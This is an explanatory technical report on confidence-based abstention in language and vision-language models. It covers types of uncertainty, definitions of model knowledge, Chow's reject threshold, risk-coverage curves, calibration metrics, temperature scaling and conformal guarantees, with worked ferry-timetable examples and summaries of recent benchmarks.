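# Confidence-based abstention in vision and language models: what "knowing when you do not know" means and how it is put into practice

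## What it means for a model not to know

A system that uses confidence-based abstention computes a score for how certain it is and replies "I don't know", or passes the question to a person, when the score is below a threshold. The method applies to language models, which take text and answer in text, and to vision-language models, which also take images or video. Both can give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and readers usually cannot tell them apart. A working abstention rule would withhold many of the wrong answers.

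Abstention resembles refusing a harmful request, and papers disagree on whether to separate the two. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of over 35,000 unanswerable questions, defines abstention as a response that refrains from directly answering, for instance by admitting a lack of knowledge or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. It distinguishes abstention from refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts a refusal to avoid harm as abstention too. Its scheme scores each exchange from 0 to 1 on whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is, and how well the exchange fits human values, and the system abstains fully if any score is zero.

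That wider usage suits someone building a chatbot, who needs a single decision about whether to respond, but it is a poor fit for studying ignorance. A model asked how to disable a ferry's bilge alarms may be highly confident in its answer, and it should decline because the answer is likely to be correct. A rough test is whether there would still be a reason to withhold the answer if it were guaranteed to be correct. If so, the model is refusing; otherwise, it is abstaining. The rest of this discussion covers only abstention.

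### One question, four failures

A model that is shown a photograph of a ferry at a quay and asked "When does the ferry reach the island?" can go wrong in at least four ways.

A model may not know the answer because the evidence is missing from its input. Suppose it is asked for a ferry's sailing time from a photograph of a harbour in which a lorry blocks the departure board. Another photograph that showed the board would solve the problem. Training on more harbours would improve the model's guess about typical sailing times, but it would not reveal the time on this board.

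A model can be unable to answer a question because it lacks knowledge that the input doesn't supply. Suppose it is asked when a ferry arrives and is shown a clear picture of a board that lists a 14:10 departure but no arrival time. To work out the answer, 15:00, it must know that the crossing takes fifty minutes. If it never learned this, a sharper picture won't help. It needs training data that contain the fact, or a way to look it up.

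Sometimes a model can't answer because the question is faulty. If a picture shows two ferries that sail at different times, a question about when "the ferry" sails is ambiguous, and the model should ask which one is meant. If the only vessel in the picture is a trawler, the question rests on a false premise, and a useful reply corrects it.

A model may not know an answer because the outcome is still open. For example, there may be only one ferry, the 14:10, with a legible departure board and a crossing time the model knows, but fog is coming in. The ferry may sail on time, late or not at all. The model can give the scheduled time or a probability, and a person on the quay could not do much better.

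| Kind of ignorance | More training data | A better image | A clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Only a better guess | Cures it | No help |
| Missing knowledge | Cures it, if the data contain the fact | No help | No help |
| Faulty question | No help | No help | Cures ambiguity; a false premise needs correcting |
| Open outcome | Better odds at most | No help | No help; only time settles it |

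The table leaves out one of the six scenarios into which Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions. Subjective questions do not fit in it, because whether the ferry is pretty is not something the model has failed to find out. Another scenario, stale questions, is a kind of missing knowledge, because the answer may have changed since training ended. They also distinguish questions with too little context from questions with no known answer by whether further details would make them answerable. In one of their examples, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give. This question has too little context, because the dose is easy to calculate once the dog's weight is known.

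### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in what it is trying to predict. Researchers usually say that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

There is a standard formula for the split, which Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trace to work by Gal in 2016. Training rarely singles out one setting of a model's internal parameters, so the formula treats the parameters θ as uncertain and averages the predictions of all the plausible settings. It then divides the entropy H of the averaged prediction Y, a measure of how spread out it is, into two parts:

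H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + H(Y | θ)

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters. It measures how much the plausible parameter settings disagree, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The other term is the average entropy within each setting, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two settings fit the training data equally well, but one predicts a 14:10 sailing with certainty and the other a 14:40 sailing with certainty. Their average prediction is fifty-fifty, which has one bit of entropy, and all of it is epistemic because it comes from the disagreement between the settings. If both settings instead predict fifty-fifty, the average still has one bit of entropy, but it is all aleatoric.

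Whether uncertainty is reducible, and therefore epistemic rather than aleatoric, depends on what further information can be obtained. If the photograph of the blocked departure board is all that anyone will ever have, many different sailing times are compatible with it, no amount of training changes that, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If somebody can walk round the lorry and take another picture, the uncertainty is epistemic. Uncertainty about the fog also becomes epistemic for a forecaster with better instruments. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is no longer a matter of chance for anyone who knows the full physical state of the coin. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features, as a second photograph does,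 can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. The survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), had already concluded that the two notions depend on context and can turn into each other.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this observation. The proof uses two places where data can be collected and a fair coin that was tossed once, with the result hidden. Every label at place 1 equals the result of that toss, while each label at place 0 is a new, independent coin flip. All the training data come from place 0, but the question is about a label at place 1. By the formula above, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden result would have none. Yet a billion more samples from place 0 would not reduce it, so by the textbook definition it is not epistemic, even though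 one sample from place 1 would remove it.

So the measure and the definition cannot both be right. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the kind of data one may still collect, and replaces the old two-way division with three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes. The boundary between the two epistemic kinds is not sharp in practice. If a small share of the training data comes from place 1, more of the same data eventually reduces the uncertainty, but the number of samples required grows as one over that share.

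Researchers still disagree about whether uncertainty divides cleanly into "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) treats the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility as separate questions. Disagreement among human annotators, for example, comes from the data, but clearer guidelines can reduce it. *Position* (2025), which argues that uncertainty quantification needs rethinking for language-model agents, shows that the schools of thought also disagree about how to classify the errors of a model too simple for its task, which persist with infinite data but disappear with a better choice of model. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 defense of the dichotomy by Sale and co-authors, who attribute its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks. The dispute matters little for abstention, because a system that declines to answer is more useful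 if it can indicate what would help, such as another photograph, and the label "epistemic" doesn't provide that information.

### The CertainlyUncertain taxonomy

*Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to images, dividing the first into three categories and the second into two. Its dataset, CertainlyUncertain, has about 178,000 questions on 95,800 images and contrasts answerable questions with unanswerable ones. The examples below come from the question-generation instructions in the paper's 2024 preprint. The last column was added for this report.

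| Category | Filed under | Unanswerable example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Epistemic | How many calories are in this meal? | Nutritional facts and the weight of the portions |
| Complexity | Epistemic | How many tree leaves are in the image? | A sharp picture and a very long count |
| Extraneous | Epistemic | What colour is the car? (after an editing program has erased the car) | The original photograph |
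| Temporal | Aleatoric | Are the two riders going to fall? | Waiting |
| Ambiguity | Aleatoric | What is the giraffe doing? (there are two) | Asking which giraffe |

The right-hand column does not match the labels. Chandu and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as unpredictability that nothing can reduce, but one clarifying question would resolve the giraffe example. Their temporal examples also include "Is the clock still working?", which a second look a minute later would answer. Their knowledge examples include a question about how the people riding two elephants are related, which no training would answer because it requires evidence about those particular people. The leaf example fits none of the four kinds in the ferry example, because the picture may well contain the answer and the difficulty is the effort of finding it.

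In the erased-object category, one program masks the object that a question asks about, such as a car, and another fills the gap with plausible background. When something such as a lorry blocks the view, the model lacks evidence about a car that may be there. But when the car is erased and the street looks empty, the question has a false premise, and a model can be entirely confident in replying that there is no car. The scoring counts both "I don't see a car" and "I don't know" as declining to answer. It also counts "Nothing" as declining when the question is what a person is holding, although that is the right answer if the person is empty-handed. A high score in this category may therefore reflect accurate perception more than an ability to recognise what the model doesn't know.

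One of the researchers also cleaned the labels, checking roughly 6,000 test examples of this kind and removing about 1,200, including some where the supposedly unanswerable question had a reasonable answer. Deciding whether a question has an answer requires judgment, and errors in that judgment become errors in any test of abstention.

### Token probabilities

Missing knowledge is the hardest of the four kinds to define, because defining it requires some account of what a model does know. That account depends on how the model produces an answer.

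A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the software draws tokens at random according to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, the same question may get different answers on different runs. A vision-language model works the same way, but first converts the image into numbers that it processes along with the text.

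The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. If a model gives "14" a probability of 0.6 as the start of its answer, and then gives ":10" a probability of 0.5, the answer "14:10" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The probability a language model assigns to a string measures how likely the model is to write that string, which is not quite how likely the string is to be true. "14:10" and "ten past two" are the same answer, but they split the probability between them. A long correct answer can have a tiny probability because there are many ways to phrase it.

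### What "the model knows that" can mean

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it a question and check the answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) argues that this test is inadequate, because a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" correctly but fail when the same fact is reworded. The paper takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and restates each for language models. In each definition, *p* is a statement, such as "platypuses are mammals".

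- *True belief*: *p* is true, and the model gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. The model must also believe whatever follows from *p*, and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Justified true belief*: *p* is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for the belief, such as a sound chain of reasoning or a source in the training data.
- *Knowledge as basic*: *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank". Read in the most extreme way, this means that a model knows whatever it outputs.
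- *Virtue*: *p* is true, and the model believes it only because of a process aimed at the truth.
- *Prediction*: the model believes *p*, and the relevant things that follow from *p* mostly turn out right as well.

Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. When asked to reason step by step, it explained that platypuses belong to an unusual group of egg-laying mammals, which satisfies the justified-true-belief definition. It also meets the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

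They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition did best, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing. Some 84% of the philosophers rejected the idea of a knowledge bank. Asked whether language models currently know anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists, and the models were those of 2024, so the exact figures deserve little weight. However, nobody knows how to test the most popular definition. A confidence score captures belief at best, so somebody has to check by other means whether the belief is true and whether the model holds it for a good reason.

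To measure what a model knows, researchers define knowledge as something they can compute. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), counts a fact as known when the model gives the right answer a probability above some cut-off, and separates facts that pass under every tested wording from those that pass only under some. Its remaining categories are facts that people know but the model does not, and things that nobody knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and defines knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from token probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In three open models, the probe ranked answers better than token probabilities did, by 40% on average. For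 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

A model that lacks knowledge may therefore never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it, and these two problems need different remedies. How common each one is depends greatly on the facts and the models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 13 language models, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark, so most of their apparent ignorance was failed recall. Letting a model reason before answering recovered some of the facts it had failed to recall. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, report nearly the opposite. They tested five smaller open models in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, many of them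 obscure. Each model answered each question eight times, and a fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. In Arabic, reasoning raised one model's share of known facts only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

Aijaz and colleagues argue that the model truly lacks these facts, because for more than nine in ten of the unknown facts, none of the eight attempts produced the right answer. Given what Gekhman and colleagues found with 1,000 attempts, eight are too few to establish that. Aijaz and colleagues partly concede this, but add that a fact nobody can get out of a model is missing for any practical purpose. That is reasonable for a system deciding whether to answer now, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to collect more data or ask the question differently.

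### Three demands in one phrase

People often say that a model should "know when it does not know". This phrase combines three requirements, and a model can meet any one of them while failing the other two. The examples below are invented.

*Confidence tracks correctness.* Suppose a model names the colour of the bus in a street photograph using only the name of the city in the caption. In one city, 90% of buses are red, and the model always answers "red" with 90% confidence. In another, 60% are green, and it always answers "green" with 60% confidence. The model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, and it is more confident in the city where it is right more often. But its confidence is the same whether the bus fills the frame or is hidden behind a wall. It also still answers "green" in the second city when the user asks for answers only above 80% confidence.

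*Confidence tracks the available evidence.* A model reads sailing times off departure boards. Its confidence is 95% when the board is sharp and 30% when it is blurred, which is about what the evidence warrants. But the port has left last winter's timetable up, and nothing in the picture shows that it is out of date, so every answer is wrong, including the confident ones. This model also answers when its confidence is below 80%, despite being instructed not to.

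*The model acts on its confidence.* A model can do this even when its confidence is useless for judging whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model answers questions about ports, and its confidence rises with the number of letters in the port's name. If it declines every question on which its confidence is under 80% and answers the rest, its behaviour follows its confidence perfectly.

Real failures are harder to classify. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with their ordinary counterparts and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. This looks like a failure to act on low confidence, if the written reasoning is a fair guide to the model's confidence.

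Aijaz and colleagues found that, on facts it did not know, Llama-3.1-8B replied with some version of "I don't know" 51.5% of the time in Arabic and 5.0% of the time in English. All five models they tested gave such replies more often in Arabic. The model may be more confident in English, or it may be equally unsure in both languages but have learned to express uncertainty mainly in Arabic. The reply rates cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not measure the model's confidence.

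## How a confidence threshold decides when to answer

The software around a model can apply the confidence threshold, so the model itself does not have to act on its confidence. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

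p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this amount is positive, which happens when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. At L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and at L = 9 it is 0.9. When L is 3, an answer with 80% confidence is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the system should give it. When L is 9, the same answer is worth −1 point, so the system should abstain. Many benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers, which makes the threshold 0 and even a wild guess worth giving.

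The rule is decades older than language models. The engineer C. K. Chow derived it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, where a rejected character went to a second scan or a human inspector. The fuller treatment is Chow (1970), reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). It allows any costs W for a correct reading, a rejection and an error. The machine rejects a character when its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − t, where

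t = (W_reject − W_correct) / (W_error − W_correct)

If the loss is −1 for a correct reading, 0 for a rejection and L for an error, then t = 1/(1 + L). The confidence threshold is 1 − t, which is again L/(1 + L).

Chow also worked out how many errors each further abstention prevents. Near a threshold of 0.5, withholding another 100 answers prevents about 50 errors and loses about 50 right answers. Near 0.95, it prevents about 5 errors and loses about 95 right answers. Preventing each further error means losing more right answers as the threshold rises, so someone who wants almost no mistakes should expect the system to abstain often.

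Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are correct, you can calculate the error rate without checking any answers. It is the average of 1 − p over the answers the system gives, where p is the probability that an answer is right. This was attractive when finding misread characters meant inspecting them by hand.

Both results assume that p is the true probability of being right, but in practice the system only has an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of image. Separate thresholds would also suit a model that is overconfident about handwritten boards, for example, but not printed ones.

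### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can say how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot, where handing control back to the driver would have to be weighed against a wrong turn of the wheel. A designer can instead choose a balance between coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system receives N questions, answers A of them and gets E of those wrong, its coverage is A/N and its selective risk is E/A.

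*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) set out this framework. Its theorems assume there is no noise, meaning that some rule available to the learner classifies everything correctly. Under that assumption, a system can reach zero error without a confidence threshold, by answering only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. In the worst case, such a system has to abstain on everything, even when the rules are as simple as a straight-line boundary. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to deep neural networks, where noise is present, and used the largest probability in the network's output as the confidence score.

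The table below lists ten answers from a hypothetical model that reads departure boards, ordered from most to least confident. Each row shows what happens if the system answers that question and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | Right | 50% | 20% |
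| 0.80 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the third gives the risk-coverage curve. With L = 3 and a threshold of 0.75, the system gives six answers, five of them right, and scores 5 − 3 = 2 points. Answering everything would score 7 − 9 = −2. With L = 9, the system gives only its three most confident answers and scores 3 points, compared with −20 for answering everything. With L = 1, using the threshold raises the score only from 4 to 5.

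A curve drawn from only a few answers tends to zigzag, as this one does. With enough questions, and scores that ranked them by their true chance of a right answer, selective risk would never rise as coverage shrank. Here it rises from 14% to 25% as coverage falls from 70% to 40%, because the wrong answer at 0.88 makes up a growing share of the remaining answers.

The best possible ranking would put all seven right answers first, giving no errors up to 70% coverage and a 30% error rate at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from this ideal the selective classification gap. At 40% coverage, the gap in the table is 25 percentage points. They also show that bad ranking is not the only possible cause. The answers to some questions can't be predicted from the input, as with the ferry and the fog, so no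 score can tell in advance which of the model's answers to them will be right.

Someone who cannot choose a value for L can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize selective risk. In the table, a 20% risk cap allows 70% coverage. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system ranks inputs by expected loss and answers those below a cut-off, and it may have to choose at random whether to answer inputs exactly at the cut-off. The choice between setting L, a risk cap or a coverage target therefore changes where the cut-off goes, but all three need the same good ranking.

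### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, and it discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Chow's threshold needs calibration, because a score of 0.75 has to mean a 75% chance of being right. The risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving every score in the table would not change it.

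The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The ten answers could be split into three bins, for scores above 0.9, from 0.7 to 0.9, and below 0.7. The differences are then 0.05, 0.0575 and 0.183, and their weighted average is 0.093. With so few answers, the result depends heavily on the choice of bins. A single bin for all ten gives 0.063, and a separate bin for each answer gives 0.313. Anyone comparing ECE figures from different papers should first check the bins and the number of questions.

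Discrimination is usually reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

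A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. The score is useless for abstention, since a threshold of 0.7 or lower lets every answer through and a higher one withholds them all.

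The opposite failure, a score that separates right answers from wrong ones but is poorly calibrated, is easier to fix. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones. The AUROC is 1, yet with a threshold of 0.9 the model still answers every question. Checking a few dozen answers with known results would reveal the problem, and raising the threshold to 0.985 would solve it. No such adjustment helps the constant score, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

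AUROC has a limitation too, since it ignores how often the model is right. If a model is 95% accurate but gives every answer the same confidence score, it can only reduce coverage by dropping answers at random, and its selective risk stays at 5%. That risk is lower than that of the model in the table everywhere except at the table model's three most confident answers, even though the constant-score model has a lower AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot note that the area under the accuracy-coverage curve has the opposite bias, favouring models that were accurate to begin with. Someone choosing a model to deploy probably cares about the curve itself at the coverage they need, while AUROC is better for testing whether the confidence score adds anything.

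### Temperature scaling

The most common way to repair calibration is temperature scaling. It works on the numbers that a network converts into probabilities, which are called logits. The method divides the logit z of each option by one positive constant T and then converts the results to probabilities as usual:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Engineers choose T using questions with known answers, so that the probabilities fit the results as well as possible. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which corrects an overconfident model. T does not change the order of the options within a question, so the model still picks the same answer.

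With two options, the confidence in the chosen answer depends only on the difference between the two logits. Dividing every difference by the same T preserves their order, so the ranking of questions, the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. The meaning of the threshold changes, however. At T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because the odds fall from 9:1 to their square root, 3:1. If 0.75 is the correct figure, an operator who set the threshold at 0.9 because L was 9 had been releasing answers at that threshold worth an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 points each.

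With three or more options, the order of questions by confidence can change. Setting T to 2 amounts to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose one question has the probabilities 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, and another has 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001. The first has the higher confidence before scaling, but the second has the higher confidence afterwards, 0.54 against 0.49. This happens because the first question has two weaker options that both gain from the flattening, whereas the second has only one other option with more than a negligible probability.

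Such swaps are usually too few to matter much. Earlier studies that Rabanser and Papernot cite found small gains in AUROC from temperature scaling. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, temperature scaling lowered ECE for three sizes of network but barely changed the selective classification gap. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks closed more of the gap than anything else they tried, because averaging adds information about which images are hard. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and Rabanser and Papernot's work on language models is preliminary.

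All of this assumes a fixed list of options. When a model writes free text, the software often samples tokens at a temperature that affects which answers appear, so the argument about ranking does not apply.

### From a test sample to a guarantee

Suppose a port operator has 399 questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.8, the model answers 200 of them and gets 18 wrong, so its selective risk is 9%. The true rate could be higher, since another 200 answers might have included more mistakes.

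An exact bound comes from asking how bad the true error rate b could be before a result as good as this one became a fluke. If errors are independent, the probability of 18 or fewer in 200 answers is a sum of binomial terms. Setting that sum to 5% gives the equation

Σ (from j = 0 to 18) C(200, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(200 − j) = 0.05

where C(200, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are wrong. The solution is b ≈ 0.131. The operator can say with 95% confidence that the true selective risk is at most 13.1%, as long as the threshold did not come from the same 399 questions.

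If the same questions were used to choose the threshold, the bound is too optimistic, because someone who tries many thresholds will find one that did well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this in a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. It sorts the answers by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 9 trials for 399 questions. Each trial is allowed a ninth of the permitted 5% chance of failure. With that stricter allowance, 18 errors in 200 answers give a bound of about 15%.

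The loss of coverage can be small when the ranking is good. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, their network was right 93.5% of the time without abstaining. When the error rate was capped at 1%, with a 99.9% chance of keeping to the cap, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a cap of 5%, it answered 96%. When the ranking is poor, the bound is still valid but may be far above the cap the operator wanted. For example, if a model that is 70% accurate gives every input the same score, no threshold can bring its error rate down to 5%.

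### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods derive their guarantee differently, by comparing the rank of a new question with those of the labelled ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) develops a general version of this argument. It applies to abstention as follows, using the operator's 399 questions.

1. Set aside questions with known answers that played no part in training the model or tuning its confidence score.
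2. Choose a loss that can never go up when the threshold goes up. Here the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right answer or abstains.
3. Choose a target for the average loss, say 5%.
4. For each possible threshold, add up the losses, add 1 more as if the next question were certain to go wrong, and divide by 400, the number of labelled questions plus the new one.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 5%.

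Since 5% of 400 is 20, and the extra 1 counts toward that limit, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers. The operator can rank the wrong answers by confidence, find the twentieth from the top, and have the system answer only when its confidence is higher than it was for that answer.

The guarantee follows from counting. The system gives a wrong answer to the new question only if its confidence in that answer is higher than its confidence in the twentieth wrong answer on the operator's list. That would put the new answer among the 20 most confident wrong answers in the whole pool of 400. If each of the 400 questions was equally likely to be the new one, the chance of this is at most 20/400, or 5%.

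The 5% refers to all questions, including those on which the system abstains. The system made 18 errors at the threshold of 0.8, so the threshold can be slightly lower and allow one more. If the system then answers 210 questions, about 9% of its answers are wrong, and the guarantee still holds. Users see only the answers, so they would probably misunderstand a promise of 5%. The operator can't use selective risk as the loss in step 2, because selective risk sometimes rises with the threshold, as it did in the ten-answer table. Controlling it requires a different procedure, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

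The assumption that each labelled question is "equally likely to be the new one" is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the labelled questions and the new one is equally probable. Questions drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. It fails if the camera or timetable changes, if a user asks only about the boards they could not read themselves, or if the operator labels only the easy photographs. The calculation does not detect these failures, because the system gets no feedback on which of its new answers are wrong.

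Even with exchangeability, the guarantee applies to the average error rate, not to any single answer. Suppose a tenth of the photographs show fog. The system might answer every clear-weather question correctly and get half of the foggy ones wrong. Its average error rate would be exactly 5%, which satisfies the guarantee, but a person asking about a foggy photograph would have a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer. The operator could calibrate a separate threshold on foggy photographs, if there are enough of them, but that guarantee would still be an average, and the error rate could be higher in thicker fog.

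The conformal guarantee also averages over the labelled samples that could have been drawn. A particular set of 399 questions can yield a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%, offset by other sets that yield lower rates. The binomial bound is stricter in this respect because it holds for at least 95% of possible samples.

### Prediction sets from 18 vision-language models

Conformal prediction, the older form of the method, produces a set of possible answers instead of deciding whether to answer. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 18 vision-language models on six collections of multiple-choice questions about images, from school science to medical scans. They calibrated on half of each collection and tested on the other half, aiming for sets that contain the right option 90% of the time.

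The simplest of the three variants scores each calibration question as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. With 99 calibration questions, the method takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A confident model that is usually right produces small sets, while an unsure one needs more options to reach 90%.

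More accurate models produced smaller sets, with a correlation of about −0.75 between accuracy and set size. Averaged over all collections and variants, sets contained 3.7 options for InternVL3 8B, an open model, and 4.9 for the older LLaVA 1.5 7B. Larger models in the same family also tended to have smaller sets. Azad and colleagues conclude that models with more knowledge also estimate their own uncertainty better.

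The data do not really support that. A model that puts more probability on the right option will have smaller sets, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Set size reflects both accuracy and this ability to discriminate, and separating the two would take a measure such as AUROC. The study also did not measure abstention. The researchers added neutral options such as "I don't know" to some questions, but for several of the collections they also instructed the models to pick an option even when unsure.

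The hardest collection, MMMU-Pro, has up to ten options per question, and the average set held between 7.4 and 9.1 of them. A score with no information could produce sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time by including nine options out of ten. Most of these models did little better than that. Their sets still contained the right answer about as often as they were supposed to, but sets this large can be almost useless because they rule out so few options.

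The promised 90% coverage also depended on calibrating with questions similar to the test questions. Averaged over the pairs of collections, 92.8% of sets contained the right option when calibration and test questions came from different collections, compared with 93.5% when they came from the same one. But the figure dropped to 83% when the calibration questions came from MMMU-Pro and the test questions came from either MMMU, its easier relative, or the medical collection. In those cases the calibration and test questions were not exchangeable, and a user relying on the promised 90% would have had no sign of the drop.

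Azad and colleagues used token probabilities for 16 of the models. These were not available for the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the researchers prompted those models to write a likelihood for each option. They tested this method on GPT-4o mini, for which both measures were available. The correlation between the two averaged 0.29 and was 0.04 on MMMU-Pro. The researchers describe the agreement as moderate to strong, which seems to overstate it.

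A system could use such sets to decide when to abstain, answering only when the set contains a single option. The 90% would not carry over to those answers. If a fifth of all sets had one option and half of those were wrong, while every larger set included the right option, 90% of all sets would still include the right option.

### Two models on the same geometry problems

*Cheap When Confident* (2026) tests thresholds directly on multiple-choice problems from MathVerse, a collection of math questions with diagrams. It compares Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, with Pixtral-12B, an open model from Mistral. Both had an accuracy between 67% and 69%, so there was no reason to prefer either on accuracy alone.

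On wrong answers, Claude Haiku's confidence averaged 0.70 and Pixtral's averaged 0.94. As the threshold rose, Claude Haiku's accuracy on the questions it still answered went from 72% to 80% when it answered 60% of them, and to 86% when it answered 40%. Pixtral's accuracy never went above 75%. About 63% of Pixtral's answers shared the same top confidence value, so a threshold had to either keep all of them or reject every answer. Pixtral was close to a constant predictor, which gives every answer the same confidence, and the value it usually gave was too high. Rescaling could lower that value, but the answers that shared it would still be tied.

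The study used only 40 problems. If each problem counts once, 40% coverage means 16 answers with about two wrong, and the upper binomial bound on the true error rate is 34%. The improvement for Claude Haiku could therefore be much smaller than it looks. The tie in Pixtral's scores is stronger evidence because it does not depend on which answers happened to be right.

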